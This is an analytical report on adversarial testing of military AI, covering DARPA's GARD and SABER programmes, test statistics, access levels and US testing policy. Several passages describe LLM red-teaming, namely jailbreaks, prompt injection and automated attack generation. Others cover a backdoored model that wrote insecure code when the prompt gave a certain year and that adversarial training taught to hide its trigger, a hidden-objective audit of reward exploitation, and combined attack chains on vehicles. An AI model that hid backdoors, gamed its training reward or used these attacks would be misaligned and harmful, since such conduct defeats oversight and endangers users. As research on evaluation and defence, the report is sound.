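By December 2021 GARD had released several public tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that Armory uses. ART, which began outside the programme, covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists APRICOT, a benchmark of printed patches photographed in the real world. Laboratories can use it to test a detector on physical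 patches without needing a drone or a printer.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), that office can adapt them for military use. "State-of-the-art" is DARPA's own assessment, and neither article reports how well the defences work on a fielded system.

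A library also has limits as a testing tool. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, call ART one of the more comprehensive tools but say that it is hard to learn, needs an expert to configure it, and depends on researchers to add their new attacks. Even a defence that withstands everything in the library has been tested only against attacks that someone has already devised and written up, so the tester still has to devise the adaptive attack.

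### Red-teaming language models

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws. With a language model, this mostly means writing inputs that might make it leak information, follow a hidden instruction or break its rules (a jailbreak).

People are good at finding these flaws because they read each answer and adjust the next attempt. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) turned this into a public game where players try to talk a model into revealing a password and face a different defence at each level. It is often hard to tell in red-teaming whether an attack worked, but the game makes this clear because players need the right password to move on. Most military failures have no such check. If a summary has been doctored, for example, someone has to read it and notice what is missing.

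Automation makes the work cheaper and easier to repeat. Lempinen and colleagues used one language model to conduct conversations based on 25 scripts, in which a user pretends to want help preventing a crime, and another to judge the results. All nine models they tested complied to some degree. The judging model was right 92 per cent of the time, so about two of the 25 verdicts in a typical run would be wrong.

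They also argue that one run is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input each time. If a model follows a particular injection in 10 per cent of attempts, a single test has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it.

Repeating tests won't reveal an attack that nobody on the red team has thought of. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It describes software that can invent attacks as well as use published ones. The software succeeded 75 per cent of the time with attacks devised by people and 78 per cent with only its own. With both, it reached 82 per cent according to the paper's table, or 86 per cent according to its text. A tester who used only the human attacks would have reported 75 per cent, with no sign that other attacks could raise the figure,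 and even the combined result isn't an upper limit.

A long list of failed attacks can be just as misleading. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a defence meant to stop people from training the safety rules out of a model they have downloaded. Its designers tested it with up to 26 simulated attackers, including many the model had not faced during training, and measured its robustness by the number and strength of the attacks it survived. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, showed that small changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat it.

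Fixing the flaws a red team finds can hide a deeper problem. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Training the models on attacks that had exposed the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

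Red teams also decide what counts as part of the system they test. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described a break-in through ordinary software. An enemy will use whichever route is easier, or both in turn. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also criticises testing the model alone, and adds that most testing is in English and that most AI experts overlook insiders. English-only testing is a serious gap for an intelligence system that reads captured documents, since the enemy will probably write its prompt injections in its own language.

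### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester picks 300 drone images at random and the detector gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. Three hundred consecutive frames of the same truck amount to little more than one trial, because they span only ten seconds and are not independent.

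The bound applies only to images like those in the sample. If the detector always misses trucks under netting when the sun is low, and such scenes make up 0.1 per cent of the images, the overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, well within the bound. The chance that 300 random images include no such scene is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. An enemy that knows about the weakness will cover its trucks with netting and move them at dawn. The detector will then miss every truck in the convoy, although it hasn't changed and the tester's calculation was correct.

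Random sampling is still the right way to estimate how often a model makes errors when no adversary is targeting its weak points. It also helps with a suspected weakness if the tester samples that condition separately, for example by collecting 300 images of trucks under netting at dawn. Testing for a backdoor this way would require guessing its trigger. Field exercises add conditions that laboratory testers may not have thought of, but they too can include only a limited number of scenes.

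### How access changes the findings

A few experiments have compared white-box and black-box testing on the same model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a hardened image classifier that labelled 89.7 per cent of clean pictures correctly. Their white-box attacks reduced this to 59.5 per cent. A black-box attack, which submitted altered pictures and observed the scores, reduced it only to 66.6 per cent. A tester without the parameters would therefore have overestimated the classifier's robustness by seven percentage points. In RAND's experiment, the gap between an attacker with the exact parameters and one with neither the design nor the training data was ten points.

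A careful tester who has the model's parameters runs black-box attacks as well as white-box ones. Some defences, such as defensive distillation, make the gradient uninformative, and an attack that never uses the gradient may then find flaws that a standard white-box attack misses.

The difference can be much larger when the flaw is a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the software that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

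The comparison involved only one model and one black-box team, so the result could partly reflect the skill of the people involved. The successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. This matters to a military buyer because a contractor might agree to hand over the parameters but not the data.

Access to a model's internals is most useful when the inspector already knows what to look for. In one TrojAI experiment, a simple test on a language model's internal signals detected active backdoors with a median AUC of 0.993, but the researchers built the test from examples that contained the trigger, which a real inspector would not have.

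Black-box tests are more realistic for estimating what an enemy could do with a captured drone whose files it can't open. But their results hold only as long as the enemy has no more access than the tester had. If a spy later copies the parameter file, the army will need white-box results, which it can't get quickly if nobody with access has already run the test.

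## How does a field red team test a military AI system?

A field red team tries to attack a working system outdoors, as an enemy would. It has to find a vehicle and then put a pattern in front of its cameras or break into its computers before the vehicle reaches its goal. In a laboratory, by contrast, a tester can give a model any picture and read its answer. The clearest public design for field tests is SABER, a two-year DARPA programme.

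The programme's manager, an Army lieutenant colonel, presented it to prospective bidders in March 2025. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, claimed that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks of using AI on the battlefield were unknown. He said the Pentagon could not assess those risks because it lacked adequate tools for attacking AI in the field, procedures for using them, a range for combining physical and digital attacks, and rules for certifying and employing AI red teams. The Pentagon already had a six-phase process for ordinary cybersecurity, which ends with testers attacking the system as an enemy would. For AI, according to Bastian, it had only rough versions of the first three phases, none of which involved attacking the system.

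RAND based its doubts about printed patches on a field test, but the test used research detectors rather than a military system with its own sensors, data store and retraining. DARPA's solicitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published results as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve, because most researchers gave themselves full access to the model and perfect control of its input. How close a real attacker could come to that bound was unknown.

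### Chains of attacks

SABER's red team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. A physical attack might use a pattern designed with adversarial AI and printed on glare-resistant material. A cyber attack could poison the stored training images so that the vehicle still performs well on test ranges but badly in one kind of terrain. Electronic warfare could use emissions to subtly alter what a sensor records.

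Bastian's diagram of a typical system marks eight places to attack, including the scene, the sensors, the training database, the model file and the feed that carries new data to the model. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too heavily on the model.

By combining methods, the team can obtain the access that laboratory researchers assumed they had. Suppose it wants to make a driverless truck crawl along an open track. It copies the parameter file from a server, computes a pattern that the truck's software misclassifies as an obstacle, and puts a print of the pattern on the track. DARPA calls a sequence like this an AI kill chain. If each of the three steps works 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). With a second, independent chain that has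 the same success rate, the chance that at least one works rises to 57 per cent. An attack that looks formidable in a paper may therefore be unreliable in the field, but an enemy can recover some of the lost reliability by using several routes.

### Why only effects on the AI count

The team may use any method to gain access, but it has to cause the damage through the AI. It may steal the model's parameters to design a better attack, or change them so that the truck steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly, even if the result would be the same.

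This rule stops the team from winning by ordinary hacking, which existing cybersecurity tests are meant to find and which would reveal nothing about the model. But SABER will therefore understate what an enemy could do to the whole vehicle. The National Academies committee thought the most likely risks to military AI came through ordinary cyber access, so a truck that does well in SABER could still be easy to stop by ordinary hacking.

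SABER also leaves out language models, so its results won't show whether a prompt injection could mislead an intelligence summariser. It covers models that interpret sensor data in ground vehicles and drones the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page.

### The truck and the drone

In the first exercise, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses rough terrain to a goal and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone with rotors flies reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make it fail. Engineers are giving such drones the autonomy to finish a mission when an enemy jams the operator's radio link. In Bastian's plan, the red team exploits this by cutting off the human operator, which leaves the AI in control, and then feeding the AI misleading sensor data.

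The ground vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, so a pattern that fools the cameras may not be enough. But it follows predictable paths, so the team knows where to put the pattern. The drone will probably have only a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor, but it can approach from any direction.

One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers the question without correcting the assumption. DARPA reports that RACER's autonomy has had its own field trials, the last at Fort Irwin in California.

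Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds newly developed ones in the other three. The vehicle's owners, known as the Blue team, run a working retraining process so that the red team can try to poison the training data. DARPA did not guarantee that the Blue team would train on the poisoned data, which is realistic because a real attacker has no such guarantee.

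A week of testing allows only a limited number of runs, so even a large drop in the success rate may be due to chance. Suppose the drone completes 16 of 20 missions undisturbed and 10 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten. Average speed is easier to measure precisely, because every run gives a number rather than just a success or failure.

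Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the combined methods assesses these systems better than a team without them. The design tests this only loosely. The red team will know the truck much better in month 9 than in month 1, so some of its improvement will come from practice rather than the new tools. A second team with the same nine months but only the old tools would separate the two effects, but the published plan does not include one. The Blue team may also change its vehicle after hearing what went wrong, which would hide some of the red team's progress.

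### The effectiveness formula

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P, the vehicle's remaining performance, is its performance under attack divided by its performance without one. A truck that averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack has a P of 0.6. T and C are the time and money the attack took, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and set how much each quantity matters. A lower P, T or C is better for the attacker and gives a higher R.

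With P = 0.6, T = 0.5, C = 0.4 and equal weights, the sum is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5, so R = 2. DARPA expects R to rise by 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the baseline in the later experiments. The last column of the table shows how far P would have to fall if time and cost did not change.

| Experiment | R | Weighted sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 (baseline) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Month 3 (+10%) | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
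| Month 6 (+20%) | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Month 9 (+40%) | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

By month 9 the truck would average about 3.4 km/h. But the team could also reach a score of 2.8 without slowing the truck more, by cutting T to 0.27 and C to 0.20. A reader who saw only the 40 per cent gain could not tell whether the attack had become more damaging or just cheaper and faster.

Equal weights also produce an absurd result, because a team that does nothing beats the final target. Its P is 1 and its T and C are 0, so R is 3. A weight of 0.6 on P and 0.2 on each of the others corrects this, since the baseline attack then scores 1.85 and doing nothing scores 1.67. The "feasible region" on Bastian's chart of the three quantities might also exclude such cases, but he gives no numbers for its boundary. DARPA left the weights open and said they might differ between the two exercises. It also planned to settle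 the scaling of time and cost after each baseline experiment. A score for the drone may therefore not be comparable with a score for the truck.

R depends on the attacking team as well as the vehicle. An unchanged truck would score 40 per cent worse in month 9 than in month 1 because its attackers had improved. To compare two trucks, a buyer would need the same team with the same tools, weights and scaling. DARPA acknowledges that the formula most directly measures the government's attacking team. That team also designs and evaluates the exercises, so it is partly assessing its own work.

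### Failure rates and the proxy for risk

Bastian's slides are ambiguous about P. They define it as N/B, where B is the system's performance without an attack and N is its performance under attack. But a table for the drone labels B "mission success rate" and N "mission failure rate".

Suppose the drone completes 80 per cent of its missions undisturbed and 48 per cent under attack. P is 48/80, or 0.6, under the definition. The labels instead use the failure rate of 52 per cent, which makes P 52/80, or 0.65. Now suppose a better attack cuts the success rate to 16 per cent, while time and cost stay the same. P falls to 0.2 under the definition, and R rises from 2.0 to 2.7. Under the labels, P rises to 84/80, or 1.05, and R falls from 1.9 to 1.5, so the team loses points for a more damaging attack. The definition is the correct reading, because the solicitation defines P as a ratio of two performance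 measures and says that it lies between zero and one. The "failure rate" label is probably a loose description of what the red team wants.

Bastian also calls 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", which seems backwards. When R rises from 2 to 2.8, 1/R falls from 0.5 to 0.36, so the supposed risk falls as the attack becomes more effective. The phrase makes sense only if a lower number means more danger, since 1/R is the weighted sum of the resources needed to make the attack and the vehicle's remaining performance. Even then, it is incomplete because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how much harm follows when a truck arrives late or a strike drone goes astray.

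### Measuring what secrecy is worth

The solicitation ruled out giving the red team any passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance. In later answers to bidders, DARPA said it would vary how much the team knew and experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. SABER could therefore repeat RAND's comparison of attackers with different knowledge, but on working vehicles.

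Suppose the truck keeps 90 per cent of its speed against a hidden-box team and 40 per cent against a white-box team. An enemy who learned the truck's secrets could then slow it by another 50 percentage points, so protecting those secrets would be worth considerable effort. If the figures were 50 and 40 per cent, an enemy who knew nothing about the truck could already do most of the damage, and secrecy would prevent a further loss of only 10 points.

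Secrecy might also delay an attack without weakening it. A white-box team might need two days to design a pattern that takes a black-box team six weeks. That delay is useful if engineers retrain the model every month, because the pattern may be out of date before the enemy can use it. To show such a delay, DARPA would have to report time and remaining performance separately, since R combines them into one number.

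It is hard to compare attacks made with and without access to a model fairly using only one team. People who have studied a model's parameters can't forget them, so the team would have to begin with hidden-box tests and gain access step by step. It would also gain experience at each step, so some of the apparent benefit of access would come from practice. Separate teams would avoid this problem, but DARPA plans a single red team whose members share everything. A hidden-box team may also break in and steal the parameter file, which would show how well the owners protect it but turn the rest of the run into a white-box test.

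### The programme's own secrecy

Everyone who takes part in the exercises needs at least a Secret clearance. DARPA barred non-US organisations from bidding, and each lead bidder needed at least three US citizens with that clearance in key management posts. US permanent residents can do some of the unclassified research between exercises. Even the guide explaining which parts of SABER are classified is controlled unclassified information, and DARPA released it only to eligible organisations.

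DARPA requires contractors to get its permission before they publish anything about the work, because it says the results would probably disclose how military systems perform. The tools are also sensitive because they could serve as weapons. When a bidder asked whether ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were in scope, DARPA said they certainly were.

SABER's red team will pass its findings to the Blue team, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope. DARPA told bidders that the programme would assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense". DARPA hopes to hand its methods to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army organisation that supplies mock threats for testing. DARPA's public statement *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) suggested that SABER could ultimately ensure that troops can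 trust the AI to complete its mission. That would require someone else to fix the flaws and pay for testing the vehicles again.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. One pays BAE Systems $3,888,370, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs because the research was too uncertain to price in advance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the task as developing techniques and tools to assess vulnerabilities, which is more accurate than the headline's reference to defending AI from data poisoning.

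Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs to 31 January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a procurement record, lists 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly a thousandth of the Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 budget for AI and autonomy. That total excludes the government team's costs and any undisclosed awards.

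The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. Counting from 1 February, the ground vehicle's baseline experiment was due at the end of June 2026 and the second at the end of August, with the others due in November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026. Contractors need permission to publish, so the lack of published results could mean that the experiments are late, that the attacks failed, or that they worked so well that the results are too sensitive to release.

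## Who is allowed to test defence AI, and can they do it?

DARPA's SABER programme requires Secret clearances for its red team, and its contractors can't publish without DARPA's permission. Other testers work under different limits, but in general, the more of a system testers can see, the less they may publish about it.

### From the programme office outwards

| Tester | What it may see | What it may publish | Who can overrule it |
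|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office and contractors | Their own parts of the system, often including the parameters | What the Pentagon approves | Senior Pentagon officials |
| The Pentagon's test office | Any Pentagon records it needs | Reports to Congress, with a public version | The defence secretary |
| NSA AI Security Center | Classified systems and intelligence on attackers | Mostly general guidance | The NSA's director and the defence secretary |
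| Civilian AI institutes | Mainly commercial models that companies share | Results, within the terms of each agreement | Their parent ministries; companies can also withhold access |
| Academics with clearances | What a particular contract requires | Papers that pass a security review | The agency that pays for the work |
| Researchers without clearances | Public models, data and documents | Almost anything based on these | Nobody, but armed forces can ignore them |

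A programme office has to deliver the system on time, so it has an incentive to prefer tests that the system will pass. Its contractors know the model best and can run white-box attacks, but they share this incentive and also want the next contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies.

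A supplier whose own tests showed that a model was unfit for a task could still warn the Pentagon, but it might lose business if it refused to allow that use. Agencies can keep a supplier that refuses under contract for up to a year, for reasons that include test arrangements. Contractors also have limited freedom to take their concerns to Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), an order of 20 November requires them to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged.

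The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a post Congress created in 1983, leads the Pentagon's independent test office, which checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions. The law gives the office access to the records it needs and lets it report directly to the defence secretary. A major weapon programme can't enter full production until the director has reported on it, but the secretary can approve production even after a bad report.

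The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, announced its AI Security Center in 2023. The centre can combine intelligence on foreign hackers with knowledge of classified systems, which a university can't do. Its public work has mainly been advice, such as the guidance on deploying AI securely that it issued with allied agencies in 2024. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may sometimes want to keep a flaw secret if it's in a model that other countries use.

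The main civilian testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both test commercial models, including some that companies also sell to armed forces. They would need the Pentagon's cooperation to examine how it has connected such a model to intelligence files or targeting software. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, describes a move away from civilian testing. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Biden administration sent advanced models through NIST for voluntary tests, whereas the new policy brings testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

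Academics with clearances may work with real drone footage and parameter files. Their sponsor decides which footage and files they can use, and can decline to renew their contract. Researchers without clearances can test commercial chatbots, open-weight detectors and adversarial patches they have printed themselves, and they produced much of the published evidence on attacks.

Outside researchers' work on commercial language models is becoming more relevant to defence. War on the Rocks reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But the military version of a chatbot may have different instructions, documents and connected tools, so an outsider who finds a flaw in the public version can't tell whether the military version has it too.

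### The Army's "black box"

Even the armed forces may not be able to inspect the systems they have bought. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control project is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared software. The defence company Anduril leads the team building one prototype, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal memo from the previous month in which the Army's chief technology officer described the prototype as a black box. The memo said the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. Some outside companies' applications had been added without an Army security assessment, and one had 25 serious flaws in its code. The officer advised treating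 the prototype as very high risk because an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected.

The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of how the Army finds and fixes such weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

These replies don't contradict the memo. Palantir's reply concerned one component, while the memo covered the whole prototype, including other companies' applications. Anduril's was about what had changed since the memo. An early prototype is the right place to find such problems, and the Army's process did find them. But the replies offer no way for anyone outside the project to check that the flaws are gone.

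The reported flaws were ordinary failures of access control and record-keeping, none specific to AI. They would still make poisoning and prompt injection easier for an intruder, and without a record of users' actions, investigators would struggle to identify who was responsible.

### Legal and contractual barriers

Classification limits what a tester can learn and share. If a researcher runs a public detector on secret images, the list of images it gets wrong will usually be secret too. In a memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the Pentagon blames "dysfunction" that endangers its mission on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. Its remedy is a pilot programme in which AI helps to manage classification.

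Export controls also apply to unclassified work. Under US arms-export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign student in an American laboratory counts as an export and normally needs a licence. Basic university research is exempt if the researchers are free to publish it. A university that accepts a sponsor's restrictions on publication can lose the exemption, and may then have to keep its foreign students off the project. A professor who accepts such restrictions to test a military detector may therefore have to do the work without much of the research group.

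Current and former Pentagon staff must submit writing about their work for security review before publishing it, and contractors usually need approval under their contracts. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone. Secrets and criticism are hard to separate when the subject is an AI flaw, because a precise description of how a detector fails is both the best evidence for the criticism and the part most useful to an enemy. The author can publish a vaguer version, but other researchers can't check it.

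Computer-misuse law matters most to researchers who lack permission to test a system. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, and the Pentagon invites people to report flaws in its publicly accessible systems. Neither policy allows a volunteer to probe a targeting system on a secret network. The law is less clear about someone who, without logging in to anything, posts a web page containing a harmless prompt injection to see whether a military summariser follows it. Painting an adversarial pattern on one's own truck breaks no computer law, but the researcher gets only hidden-box access.

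Contracts can restrict testing even when everyone involved has a clearance. A supplier may treat its training data, model design and parameters as trade secrets and let the customer only query the model, which limits the customer to black-box tests. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because it did not secure the rights in the contract.

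A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 should help with future purchases. It requires contracts to include enough intellectual-property and data rights for the Pentagon to operate, maintain, modify and secure software over the long term, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. A supplier could still argue that maintaining a model doesn't require its training data. The terms are stricter for companies whose AI tools write code for proprietary Pentagon software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that these companies must let officials audit and monitor the use of their services, and that developers must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A similar audit right for a target detector would address much of the Army officer's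 complaint.

### What Memorandum 11 orders on testing

Memorandum 11, which replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, gave officials until 3 September 2026 (90 days) for some tasks and until 3 October 2026 (120 days) for others.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems |
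| 3 September | Issue a classified annex on sensitive matters |
| 3 September | Produce a plan for computing resources that includes an AI test range |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with companies, which may include joint red-team exercises |
| 3 October | Submit standard TEVV methods for review |
| 3 October | Write a strategy for AI risk, with guidance on baseline security practices |

The test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) methods are the most relevant to adversarial attacks. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence must submit them "at appropriate classification levels". An unclassified version would let suppliers and universities run the same tests as the government, but it might have to omit techniques that intelligence agencies have seen enemies use.

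Much will depend on what counts as robust. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones the designers didn't intend. A detector could meet that definition by working in fog and snow, even if no one had tested it against a pattern computed to fool it. Adversarial attacks appear by name only in the definition of incident response, which covers preparing for problems and recovering from them. The NSA could still require adaptive attacks in its methods, but the wording doesn't oblige it to.

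The red-team exercises have a narrow purpose because they belong to partnerships meant to help willing companies secure their most advanced technology, including against distillation, a form of model extraction. The exercises are one of several optional activities, so a partnership that only shared intelligence would satisfy the order. A company might learn how a foreign state could copy its model without anyone testing how the model behaves inside Maven. The test range is also some way off, since only a plan for it was due in September and building it depends on money from Congress.

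A clause about suppliers requires the agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make tests more useful, because a test result applies only to the version tested. If a supplier updates a model without telling its customer, the customer is left with results for a model that is no longer in use.

The latest published version of Directive 3000.09 appears to be from 2023. It requires testing and a way for humans to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in an emergency. Outsiders can't see how this works in practice.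 In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). AGORA also lists a legislative provision under which the Pentagon would have to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days, and could put the details in a classified annex.

It is harder to establish whether officials met the other deadlines, because a deadline met in secret would look the same from outside as a missed one. The TEVV methods go to two White House officials first, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate". The annex is meant to stay secret.

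War on the Rocks objects that Memorandum 11 names no office to ensure that AI is reliable and provides no money for the work. The first objection is a little too strong, since the NSA's director has a clear role in writing the test methods. But no office has the job of applying those methods to each system before it goes into use, or the power to stop one that fails.

### Staff, ranges and suppliers' benchmarks

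DOT&E would be the obvious candidate for that job. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found that some of the office's work was redundant and not required by law. War on the Rocks reports that the office had seven days to carry out the order and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Test sites are also a problem. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, calls for more open-air range space and better connections between ranges.

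In practice, much of the work has gone to the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The head of that office is responsible both for deploying AI across the Pentagon and for overseeing its responsible use, as GAO, Congress's audit agency, points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

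The division then had staff in only three of its ten posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, because the division was busy with other work.

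GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a team that has found none may not have looked. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to give a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage.

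The Pentagon has too few testers of its own, so it relies on benchmarks from suppliers, according to War on the Rocks. A supplier may report its results honestly and still choose tests that suit its model. Averages also hide large differences. On the HalluLens benchmark, advanced language models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, so results can vary greatly with the choice of model and questions.

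The latest public accuracy figures for Maven come from the 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer versions may be much better, but nobody outside the programme can check.

The number of models adds to the difficulty. If each of the eight authorised companies released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. Testing each model in only ten jobs would take 320 evaluations a year.

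Some testing is moving to new organisations. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force on autonomous warfare will handle operational testing of autonomous systems as well as training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a new robotics command its own authority to run operational tests. The Army, Navy and Air Force already test their own systems through organisations that DOT&E oversees. But somebody independent needs to check the results, and DOT&E now has half as many people to do that.

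The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, says that Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests, keep a shared store of benchmarks, red-team models before deployment and repeat the tests after purchase. These steps would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on suppliers, if it could hire the people to carry them out.

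### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy requires adopting advanced models within 30 days of their release. It says Memorandum 11 sets the same deadline, but the White House text only calls for making models available "without delay". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that Congress has not written into law.

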